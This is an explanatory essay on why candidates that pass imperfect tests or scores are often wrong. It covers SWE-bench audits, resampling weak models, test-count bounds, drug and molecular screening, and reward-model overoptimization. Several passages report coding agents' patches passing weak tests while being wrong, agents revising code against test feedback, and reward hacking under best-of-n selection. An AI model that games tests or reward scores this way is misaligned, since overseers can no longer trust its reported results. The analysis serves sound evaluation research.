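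Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that appear only in other people's fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps by having a language model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed, then wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8 per cent, and the leading agent's score fell to 62.2 per cent. One task in the web framework Django involved sending a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

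If the new tests are right, the odds that a passing patch was good were about 4 to 1, far better than SPR or Prophet achieved. However, Yu and colleagues had to repair the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests demanded details of the official fix. Some excessive demands probably remain. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 55 Django patches that they had classed as wrong, nearly all because the patches failed these tests. An AI model judged that the problem description clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. A person should repeat this check before anyone relies on the result. Still, the estimate that one in five passing patches is bad is probably too high if a patch only has to do what the problem description asks, and more accurate if it has to behave like the official fix.

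Another audit, PatchDiff, ran into the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues report that the auditors ran all of the projects' own tests, including ones the benchmark leaves out, on 877 passing patches, and 68 of the patches failed. Generated inputs then showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the official fix. The auditors inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the descriptions did not specify what the program should do.

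OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cited flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data as reasons for dropping the benchmark. The company recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the newer tasks were broken too. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, which lowers s. Others checked too little of the requested feature, which raises f.

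Maintainers also require more of a contribution than passing the tests. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and would have merged only about half of those that passed. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted. Some of the AI patches worked but were badly written, so the share of passing patches that were functionally wrong must be smaller than half.

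False passes are more common for security bugs, where the usual test is whether a known attack still crashes the program. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 such bugs. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the fix only about 61 per cent of the time. One patch for php made the program report an error whenever its inputs looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke legitimate uses, much as GenProg's deletions did. *SoK* (2026), a study of an AI security competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found by manual review that 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check (38 per cent) were wrong. The share was between 16 and 21 per cent for the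 more accurate competition systems, which were helped by extra attack inputs, random testing after the patch, or a language model's review.

Agents often write tests for their own patches, and the weaknesses in these tests can be easy to miss. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them provides 0 bits of evidence that the patch did anything.

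Revising a patch until it passes also produces false passes. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and another tool generated tests for them. At first 229 patches passed these tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model used the generated tests to revise its patches, 251 passed, but 64 of them failed the hidden tests. The number of patches that passed the generated tests therefore rose by 22, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

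Some teams add an AI reviewer after the tests. Shen and colleagues measured s and f for such a reviewer, so the odds rule applies directly. At a high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 33 of 35 correct patches and 25 of 55 wrong ones, so s is 0.94, f is 0.45 and their ratio is 2.1, or about one bit. If 83.3 per cent of the patches that reach the reviewer are correct, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, the odds that a patch is correct are 5 to 1 before the review and about 10 to 1 after the reviewer accepts it, which means 91.2 per cent of accepted patches are correct. At the low effort setting, the reviewer accepted 37 of the wrong patches, so the share would be 87.5 per cent.

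A review provides one bit for about 12 cents, which is worth paying, but reaching 99 per cent would take another 3.3 bits. These figures also depend on which patches are really wrong, which is uncertain. If some of the 25 patches that the reviewer let through were acceptable, its true f is lower.

### When a weak model cannot catch up

Language models are cheap to run, so a weak one can retry a problem until its answer passes a test. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested whether this lets a weak model match a strong one. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, which both come with a few basic tests and have extended versions with many more. A program got through the filter if it passed the basic tests, and it counted as correct if it also passed the extended ones.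 Each model wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise.

The less often a model wrote a correct program in one attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate", which differs from the false-pass rate, f. They suggest that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

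That may be true, but the odds rule predicts the same pattern even if wrong programs pass equally often for every model. Suppose all correct programs pass and a quarter of wrong ones do, so s/f is 4. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, 97 per cent of its passing programs are correct. The figure falls to 80 per cent for a model that is right half the time and 50 per cent for one that is right a fifth of the time. The effect was strongest on exercises with poor basic tests, which the rule also predicts.

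However often it tries, a weak model can be no more accurate than its passing programs are. Because of this ceiling, it can never match a single attempt by a strong model if

P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that its program passes)

The comparison even favours the weak model, because the strong one gets a single attempt and no tests.

Figures from Stroebl and colleagues for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how far repeated attempts can raise its accuracy. On HumanEval, correct programs always passed the tests (s = 1) and wrong ones passed a quarter of the time (f = 0.25). They divide the exercises into easy ones, 58 per cent of the total, which the model got right 87 per cent of the time, and hard ones, which it got right 13 per cent of the time. With one attempt per exercise, it is right 56 per cent of the time overall. If it tries until something passes, the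 odds rule gives 96 per cent on the easy exercises and 37 per cent on the hard ones, which averages to 72 per cent. In this simplified version of the data, Llama 3.1 8B cannot match a model that is right more than 72 per cent of the time at the first attempt, however many attempts it makes.

Late passes also deserve less trust than early ones, because the tester doesn't know whether an exercise is easy or hard, and each failure makes it more likely to be hard. If p were known, earlier failures would make no difference. With the same numbers, a program that passes on the first attempt has an 84 per cent chance of being right, compared with 58 per cent on the second attempt and 42 per cent on the third. If the penalty for shipping a wrong program equals the reward for a right one, the third attempt loses more than it gains on average, even ignoring the computing used. If the penalty is large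 enough, it is best to make no attempts at all. In the experiments, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models examined.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o the strongest, so the rankings are out of date. The exercises are also small, and some leave unusual cases, such as an empty list, undefined, so a few programs counted as wrong may only reflect a different reading of the task. None of this affects the inequality, which applies to any pair of models once someone has measured the two probabilities with the checker in use. The ceiling disappears only if f is zero, as with a sound proof checker and a correctly stated theorem.

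## How the number of alternatives changes the odds

When a tester works on a single task and takes the first candidate that passes, trying more candidates raises coverage but doesn't change the odds that a passing candidate is good. Most searches, though, cover many tasks, some much harder than others.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Suppose a company gives a model a large batch of programming tasks. Half are easy, and each program the model writes for them has a probability p = 0.5 of being good. The rest are hard, with p = 0.001. Good programs always pass the tests, and bad ones pass 1 per cent of the time. The model works on each task until a program passes or it runs out of attempts.

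| Most attempts per task | Tasks solved | Tasks with a false pass | Share of passing programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 0.7% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 5.2% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 30.9% | 63.0% |
| Unlimited | 54.1% | 45.9% | 54.1% |

A passing program is right 99 per cent of the time on an easy task and 9 per cent of the time on a hard one. As in the coding exercises of Stroebl and colleagues, programs that pass only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, so the overall share of passing programs that are right falls as attempts increase. Going from ten attempts to unlimited attempts solves another 4 per cent of the tasks and produces passing but wrong programs for another 41 per cent.

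If the model can never solve a task and each attempt has probability f of falsely passing the test, the chance of at least one false pass in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to Nf when Nf is small. At f = 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false passes reduce the share of tasks solved by at most N times the average f, compared with a test that has the same true-pass rate and no false passes. False passes therefore do little damage as long as N is much smaller than 1/f.

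Forecasts of coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, are also too high if they ignore differences in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96 per cent coverage. The figure measured in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model gained only 1.6 percentage points. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models' failures had been independent, but they tended to fail on the same problems.

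Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks. Attempt number k + 1 raises a task's chance of being solved by p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). A sixteenth attempt therefore adds 2.4 percentage points for a task with p = 1/16, but less than 0.1 points for either kind of task in the table. At least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed give harder tasks more attempts. On workloads that the models mostly failed, the best published rule of this kind captured at most 13 per cent of the possible gain, even when Bae supplied the true value of p for every task.

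Knowing which tasks are solvable helped much more. With an average of 16 attempts per problem and a perfect checker, the small model Pythia-1.4B solved 14 per cent of its mathematics problems when it took them in turn, and 27 per cent when a related model's past results guided the choice of problem. This advantage almost disappeared when Bae simulated a checker with a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, because the checker soon accepted wrong answers to most of the problems the model had little chance of solving, which removed them from the queue.

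### Choosing from a fixed list

A tester may instead start with a list of H alternatives, run them all through the same tests and keep one that passes everything. Each bad alternative adds another chance of a false pass, so a longer list needs more tests, but surprisingly few extra ones.

Call an alternative bad if it fails in more than a fraction e of real uses. (This is more lenient than the sorting specification, which allows no failures.) If each test is an independent draw from real use, a bad alternative passes one test with probability at most 1 − e, and all m tests with probability at most (1 − e)^m. There are at most H bad alternatives, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any bad alternative passes every test is at most H(1 − e)^m. To keep it below some small number d, we need

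H(1 − e)^m ≤ d

ln H + m ln(1 − e) ≤ ln d

Since ln(1 − e) is never more than −e, this holds whenever

m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/d))/e

With 2^20 alternatives (about a million), a tolerated error rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 1,850 tests. A single alternative would need about 460, so a list a million times as long needs only four times as many tests. Each doubling of the list adds about 70. Long and Rinard's largest search spaces held about 12 times as many edits as their standard ones. By this formula, offsetting that increase would take about 250 more tests, but the test suites stayed the same.

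Passing one test provides only 0.0145 bits of evidence against an alternative that fails 1 per cent of the time. About 70 passed tests make one bit, which offsets one doubling of the number of alternatives. The 1,850 tests supply nearly 27 bits, of which 20 offset the million alternatives and the other 6.6 provide the 99 per cent confidence.

That 99 per cent is the chance that no bad alternative gets through, not the chance that a survivor is good. Suppose only one such list in a thousand contains a good alternative. Then, out of a thousand lists, about one yields a good survivor and up to ten yield a bad one, so a survivor may have only a 9 per cent chance of being good, as on the hard tasks above. The odds rule still applies, with the whole list in place of a single candidate, coverage in place of p, and d in place of f. Someone who doubts that the list contains anything good should choose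 a smaller d, and each tenfold reduction requires another 230 tests.

The tests must also resemble real use for the bound to hold. If none of 1,850 lists of numbers contains a repeat, the tests will miss the program that drops repeats. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If they are near copies of one another, 1,850 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

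The list also can't depend on the test results. Suppose a coding agent revises its program up to ten times and stops at the first version that passes. If it learns only that each version failed, the ten versions count as a list of ten, and about 690 tests are enough. If it also learns how many tests each version passed, its next version can depend on that number, so H has to include every version it might have written in response. The formula then gives about 8,600 tests. If the agent can read the tests, it could write a program that stores the right answers, and the bound gives no useful assurance.

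Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, connected this reasoning with the old advice to prefer simple explanations. They showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the examples is an efficient way to learn. Short rules help because there are few of them. There are at most 2^20 programs exactly 20 bits long. Allowing every program of up to a thousand bytes would admit far more, and would raise the number of tests required to about 555,000.

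The derivation above uses only the number of alternatives, so a million long, convoluted programs that someone wrote down before seeing the tests get the same guarantee as a million short ones. This supports the statistician Cosma Shalizi's objection, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), to the view of some writers on machine learning that such results prove Occam's razor.

Developers often choose how many answers a model should sample per question by plotting its accuracy against that number and picking the value that looks best. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many generated answers are needed to make that choice safely on a benchmark of 100 questions, with 1 to 64 samples per question. A standard method needs 192,000 answers, or 3,000 runs of 64, to estimate all 64 accuracies to within about 3 percentage points with 95 per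 cent confidence. Estimating a single accuracy chosen in advance takes about 1,000 runs by the usual approximation, so considering 64 alternatives roughly triples the number of runs, far less than a 64-fold increase. Sarkar and Baichoo's own method, which returns to the same questions in every round, reduced the total to 79,133 answers in a new study.

### A better test or more candidates

Drug companies also screen long lists of candidates, but they test them on cells or mice rather than in real use, so the scores only correlate with how well a drug works in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked whether a company gains more from screening more candidates or from using a test with a higher correlation.

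In their model each candidate has a test score Y and a true clinical value R, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together they follow a bivariate normal distribution. On a plot of Y against R the candidates form an oval cloud, which is narrow when the correlation ρ is close to 1 and round when it is 0. The company takes a candidate forward if Y reaches a threshold y, and the candidate is good if R reaches a threshold r. The share of good candidates among those taken forward is

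P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The number of candidates the company can screen determines how high it can set y. If it can screen a thousand for each one it takes forward, it can demand a score 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which only the top thousandth reach. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is good. The formula then gives these shares of good candidates among those taken forward:

| Correlation (ρ) | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
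|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

A company that screens a thousand candidates with a correlation of 0.5 gains as much by raising the correlation to 0.6 as by screening ten times as many candidates. If the correlation starts at 0.1, raising it to 0.2 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that, over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold, sometimes a hundredfold, change in screening efficiency. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 change in correlation as experimental noise.

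Using several mediocre tests did not make up for lacking a good one. In one comparison, a tenth of the candidates were good and each test kept the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, with all correlations at 0.6, found one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates they let through were bad.

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory methods became vastly more efficient. They hypothesize that the best tests fall out of use because they succeed. Good models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective drugs, which left little reason to look for more. In their account, research then moved on to diseases whose models predict poorly, and the falling correlation between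 the models' predictions and results in patients cancelled the gains in speed.

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, adds historical cases. In the 1930s, screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals yielded more antibacterial drugs than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated targets did around 2000. Drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus became practical only after researchers could get the viral RNA to copy itself reliably in cell cultures, where they could test compounds on it. The follow-up estimates that a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.5 across all the work before human trials could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters them.

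Scannell and colleagues also concede that companies can rarely measure the correlation. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence takes hundreds of candidates with known results in people, and only candidates that passed the earlier tests reach people. They therefore recommend structured judgement, in which experts compare a disease model with the human disease point by point and give a range for the correlation.

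The arithmetic is sound, but the historical explanation is less secure. Without measured correlations, the evidence that they declined comes largely from the failures the decline is supposed to explain. A fall in the share of good candidates would produce the same failures. If 1 candidate in 1,000 were good instead of 1 in 100, the 23 per cent in the table would drop to about 5 per cent, roughly the same drop as if the correlation fell from 0.5 to just over 0.2. Scannell and Bosley note that standards rise as better drugs reach the market, so fewer candidates count as good.

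More recent results are consistent with their account but don't settle it. The follow-up cites Shih and colleagues' analysis of about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease, in which acid-suppressing drugs succeeded very often and cancer drugs very rarely. Projects supported by human genetics have been about twice as likely to succeed as others. Drug approvals have also risen since 2010, which Ringel and colleagues attribute partly to models that match patients better. But those models often concern rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where a good candidate may also be easier to find.

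### The checker's error curve

The normal model can overstate the benefit of large searches. It implies that with any positive correlation, however low, a company that kept raising its threshold would eventually take forward almost only good candidates. With real tests, the share of good candidates can level off far below that.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains the levelling off that occurs when a language model answers a question repeatedly and a checker scores the answers. The user sets a threshold and takes the first answer that reaches it. Each threshold has its own true-pass rate s and false-pass rate f, and plotting s against f for all thresholds gives the checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the origin, where the checker accepts almost nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

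Raising the threshold moves the search down the curve towards the origin. The user needs 1/(sp + f(1 − p)) answers on average to get one that passes, so a strict threshold is how a large budget gets spent. The odds that the accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) × s/f, as before. If the curve runs smoothly into the origin, s/f approaches its slope there, L, and accuracy approaches

pL/(pL + 1 − p)

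Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time, and we sample answers until one scores above a threshold. Let s be the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. If the curve of s against f has a slope of 4 at the origin, accuracy approaches 50 per cent as the sampling budget grows and the threshold rises. If the slope is 36, accuracy approaches 90 per cent. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers leads to the same limit as N grows. But if the curve bends steadily downwards, so that s/f never falls as the threshold rises, this method is no more accurate than using a threshold with the same average number of samples.

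At small budgets, accuracy depends on the other end of the curve, where the checker rejects only the worst answers. A checker that catches obviously wrong answers gives quick early gains, but later gains require it to tell correct answers from the most convincing wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that one ability barely constrains the other. Whatever accuracies a user has seen up to some budget, the final accuracy could still be 0 or 100 per cent. If the curve bends steadily downwards, accuracy cannot fall as the budget grows, but it may stop improving at once or climb to 100 per cent.

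The experiments agreed closely with these formulas. Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few school mathematics questions and used them to estimate the curves. On one question, several checkers gave almost identical results when choosing among up to three answers, but their results diverged with more. Across the full set of questions, a checker with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion when choosing among a few answers but fell behind when choosing among many. A trial with only a few answers per question would have shown no advantage for the larger checker.

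Averages over many questions can hide this. Sarkar and Baichoo plotted the accuracy of the top-scoring answer separately for 60 of the 250 questions in a mathematics test. The average for the whole test rose smoothly with the number of samples, but the curves for individual questions were spread from 0 to 1.

Bae measured parts of the curve for reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30 per cent of the time. For the best model on mathematics, a threshold that accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers accepted 54 per cent of correct ones, a strength of about 11. A stricter threshold accepted 1 per cent of wrong answers and 15 per cent of correct ones, a strength of about 15. The stricter threshold raised the strength by half a bit but rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct answers that the looser one accepted.

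On hard graduate-level science questions, another reward model accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of correct ones, so its acceptance did not help distinguish them (a strength of 1, or zero bits). With an average of two attempts per question, the search ended with correct answers to 1.0 per cent of the questions and wrong answers to 7.8 per cent. About one in nine accepted answers was correct, roughly the same share as among unchecked answers.

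## How hard to select on an imperfect score

When a search returns the top-scoring candidate, trying more candidates increases the selection pressure. The winner of a larger batch may be a better design, or its score may just overstate its quality by more. How hard to select depends on which is more likely.

### How much of a winning score is real

A candidate's score is its true value plus an error:

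score = value + error

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The chance that one error exceeds a level t is then roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out a factor that changes much more slowly. Among N candidates, about N e^(−t²/2) errors exceed t, and the largest lies near the level at which this number drops to one:

N e^(−t²/2) = 1

t² = 2 ln N

t = √(2 ln N)

This slightly overestimates the average largest error, giving 3.7 for 1,000 candidates when the true average is 3.2. The average is 4.9 for a million candidates and 6.1 for a billion, so it less than doubles when a search grows from a thousand candidates to a billion.

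The winner rarely has the largest error in the batch, because a high value also helps it to win. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of its score is real. If value and error are independent and normal, with averages of zero, a candidate with score x has

expected value = x × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances, half of a winning score is real. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 on average and is worth 2.3, while the best of a million scores 6.9 and is worth 3.4. If the error's standard deviation were three times the value's, only a tenth of the winning score would be real.

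Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. Under these assumptions, it makes a forecast of 6.9 too high, but the highest-scoring design is still the best choice. The top scorer among a million designs is better, on average, than the top scorer among a thousand.

The choice does change if some scores are less reliable than others. If values again have variance 1, a score of 4 with error variance 1 implies an expected value of 2, while a score of 5 with error variance 3 implies only 1.25, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. This correction requires knowing the variances, and a wide search will also tend to pick candidates whose error variance was underestimated.

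### When extreme errors are common

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but less rare under distributions with heavier tails. Suppose good designs have a value of 3 and bad ones a value of 0, and the error exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t². For a threshold t of 4 or more, a bad design scores above t with probability 1/t² and a good one with probability 1/(t − 3)². The filter strength, s/f, is therefore (t/(t − 3))².

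| Threshold (t) | Strength with this heavy-tailed error | Strength with normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 79,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 1.06 | about 10^128 |

With the heavy-tailed error, keeping only scores above 100 applies great selection pressure but gives less than a tenth of a bit of evidence that the survivors are good. A bad design needs an error of at least 100 to pass and a good one needs at least 97, and errors that large are almost equally common. With normal errors, an error of at least 97 is vastly more likely than one of at least 100. An exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), lies on the border between the two. As the cutoff rises, the ratio of a good design's chance of passing to a bad one's levels off at e³, or about 20, the kind of ceiling that Dorner and colleagues derived from a checker's error curve.

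Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso called this failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the extreme case, the average value of the selected candidates falls back to that of the unselected ones.

That result requires error and value to be independent, the error's tail to be heavier than exponential, and the value's tail to be much lighter than the error's. If true values have an equally heavy tail, a huge score is about as likely to come from a huge value as from a huge error, and hard selection still helps. If error instead depends on value, with bad candidates having larger errors than good ones, selecting harder can make the result worse than a random pick, even when every distribution is normal.

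### Screening billions of molecules

Drug chemists run some of the largest searches that rank candidates by score. Docking software fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of a target protein and scores how well it should bind. Chemists then have a few dozen or a few hundred of the high-scoring molecules made and tested. The number of molecules a chemist can choose from grew from 3.5 million in 2016 to over 29 billion by 2023, because suppliers now make them to order.

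Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how this growth affects scores. They docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, proteins through which cells detect chemical signals. They then drew random subsets ranging from 100,000 molecules to a billion where the library was large enough. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase in subset size improved the scores of the top 5,000 by a roughly constant amount. The gains would have shrunk if the scores had followed a normal distribution.

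The very best score in each subset improved even faster, but when Lyu and colleagues inspected these molecules, they found that flaws in the scoring had put them at the top. Some were in strained shapes, and others had the wrong electric charges on their atoms. Many were wrong tautomers, versions of a molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98 per cent of the top 100 were wrong tautomers. Beyond the top 100,000, such artefacts almost disappeared.

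A simplified example from the same paper explains the crowding. Suppose 1 in 100,000 molecules is an artefact that outranks everything else. A library of a million contains 10 of them, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 wastes 10 tests in the smaller screen and all 100 in the larger one.

Artefacts are equally common in both libraries, but the selection pressure differs. Choosing 100 molecules to test from a million applies 13 bits of pressure, and choosing 100 from a billion applies 23. Artefacts this rare fill the whole selection at about 17 bits, which is the pressure of choosing 100 from ten million.

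Artefacts this rare are hard to discover before the full screen. Chemists usually check a docking set-up on a small collection of molecules first, but if about one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, a trial on 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

Even so, larger screens have done better in laboratory tests. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares screens of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, an antibiotic-destroying enzyme like TEM-1. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found more potent inhibitors.

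*Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the study, gives the hit rates as 11.4 per cent for the smaller library and 22.4 per cent for the larger one. The doubling is weak evidence by itself, because the smaller screen tested only 44 molecules, and its five hits are compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 25 per cent. A comparison of 44 molecules from each screen is more convincing, because the larger library produced 21 hits (47.7 per cent) and the smaller one produced 5.

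The trend continued in a larger library. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searched 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of the same enzyme. Among 187 of their picks, 27 were fairly strong inhibitors, compared with 11 among the 187 top-scoring molecules tested from the 1.7 billion. Growing experience with this enzyme may explain part of the improvement since the first screen. On another target, *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports better results from 2.6 billion molecules than from 7 million, but only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested in the laboratory.

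Both findings can hold because chemists do not have to pick from the very top. Mailhot and colleagues report that in earlier screens, hit rates were best at around the top 1 in 100,000, and artefacts began to appear within the top 1 in a million. In a library of 1.7 billion molecules, the top 1 in 100,000 is 17,000 molecules, of which only the first 1,700 are in the range where artefacts appear. A larger library also puts more molecules just below that range, so chemists can reject those that look implausible or too similar to known drugs and still have high scorers left.

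The chemists removed more of the artefacts by using what they knew about the target. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so they had only those made. Of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group from the screen of 1.7 billion, over 96 per cent had a negative charge, and most of the others were artefacts.

Some artefacts got past this rule too. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes a test of 128 very high-scoring molecules from the same screen, which no one had made before. A second scoring method flagged 39 of them as suspicious, and none of those was active. Of the other 89, 51 were active, so excluding the flagged molecules raised the hit rate from 40 to 57 per cent. The second method passed all 51 active molecules but also 38 of the 77 inactive ones, so a pass gave only about one bit of evidence that a molecule was active. It still helped because the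 two methods had different flaws.

### Reward models and the best of n answers

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use a reward model to choose among answers. They usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score predicts what people would prefer. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of what happens when a search selects too hard on such a score.

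"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. The gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers were used to train and check smaller "proxy" models. The researchers then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

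To put different amounts of optimisation on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers depart from what the model would normally write. For the best of n answers it equals

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For large n this is the selection pressure minus about 1.4 bits, though the formula gives it in nats, units of 1.44 bits. With d standing for the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold scores, measured from a starting level of zero:

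best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning gradually changes the model so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger β, the losses begin sooner.

The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because KL is the square of d, and n grows exponentially with KL, the decline can stretch over a very large range of n. Under the formula, a gold score that peaked at about 150 answers would return to its starting level only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because each step builds on earlier changes.

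Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The models were GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was also a model, so the fitted numbers are mainly of historical interest. The rise and fall of the gold score matters more widely. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error could not have produced it, since the true value would then have kept rising with the proxy score.

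*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that a wider spread in the scores of wrong answers is enough to make selection fail when many answers are sampled. Suppose right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. As the number of samples grows, accuracy first climbs because of the right answers' higher average. It then falls towards zero because the top wrong score rises faster than the top right one.

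The turning point comes roughly where the two top scores meet. Write μ for the averages and σ for the standard deviations, with c for correct and w for wrong:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

√(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c)

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the turning point is about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, the turning point is about 7. A user who slightly misjudges the spread could therefore be wrong about the safe number of samples by a factor of hundreds.

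Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Some accuracy curves rose steadily, and others levelled off or fell.

How bad can it get? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model. If ε is the model's root-mean-square error over all the answers that a generator writes, and a share p of those answers are good, then in the worst case every method falls short of a random good answer by at least

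ε/(4√p)

provided p is no more than 1/16. The loss grows as good answers become rarer because a small average error can conceal a large one where it matters. If all the error falls on 1 per cent of the answers, it is ten times the average there, and a search for rare answers may spend its whole time in that 1 per cent. With p at 1 per cent, the unavoidable loss is 2.5ε.

An imperfect score can do more damage when a search uses it to discard partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested searches that repeatedly kept the partial solutions a verifier rated most promising. These searches did better than repeated sampling when samples were few, but worse as the number grew. The verifier sometimes discarded every valid partial solution, and sampling more from those that remained could not make up for the loss.

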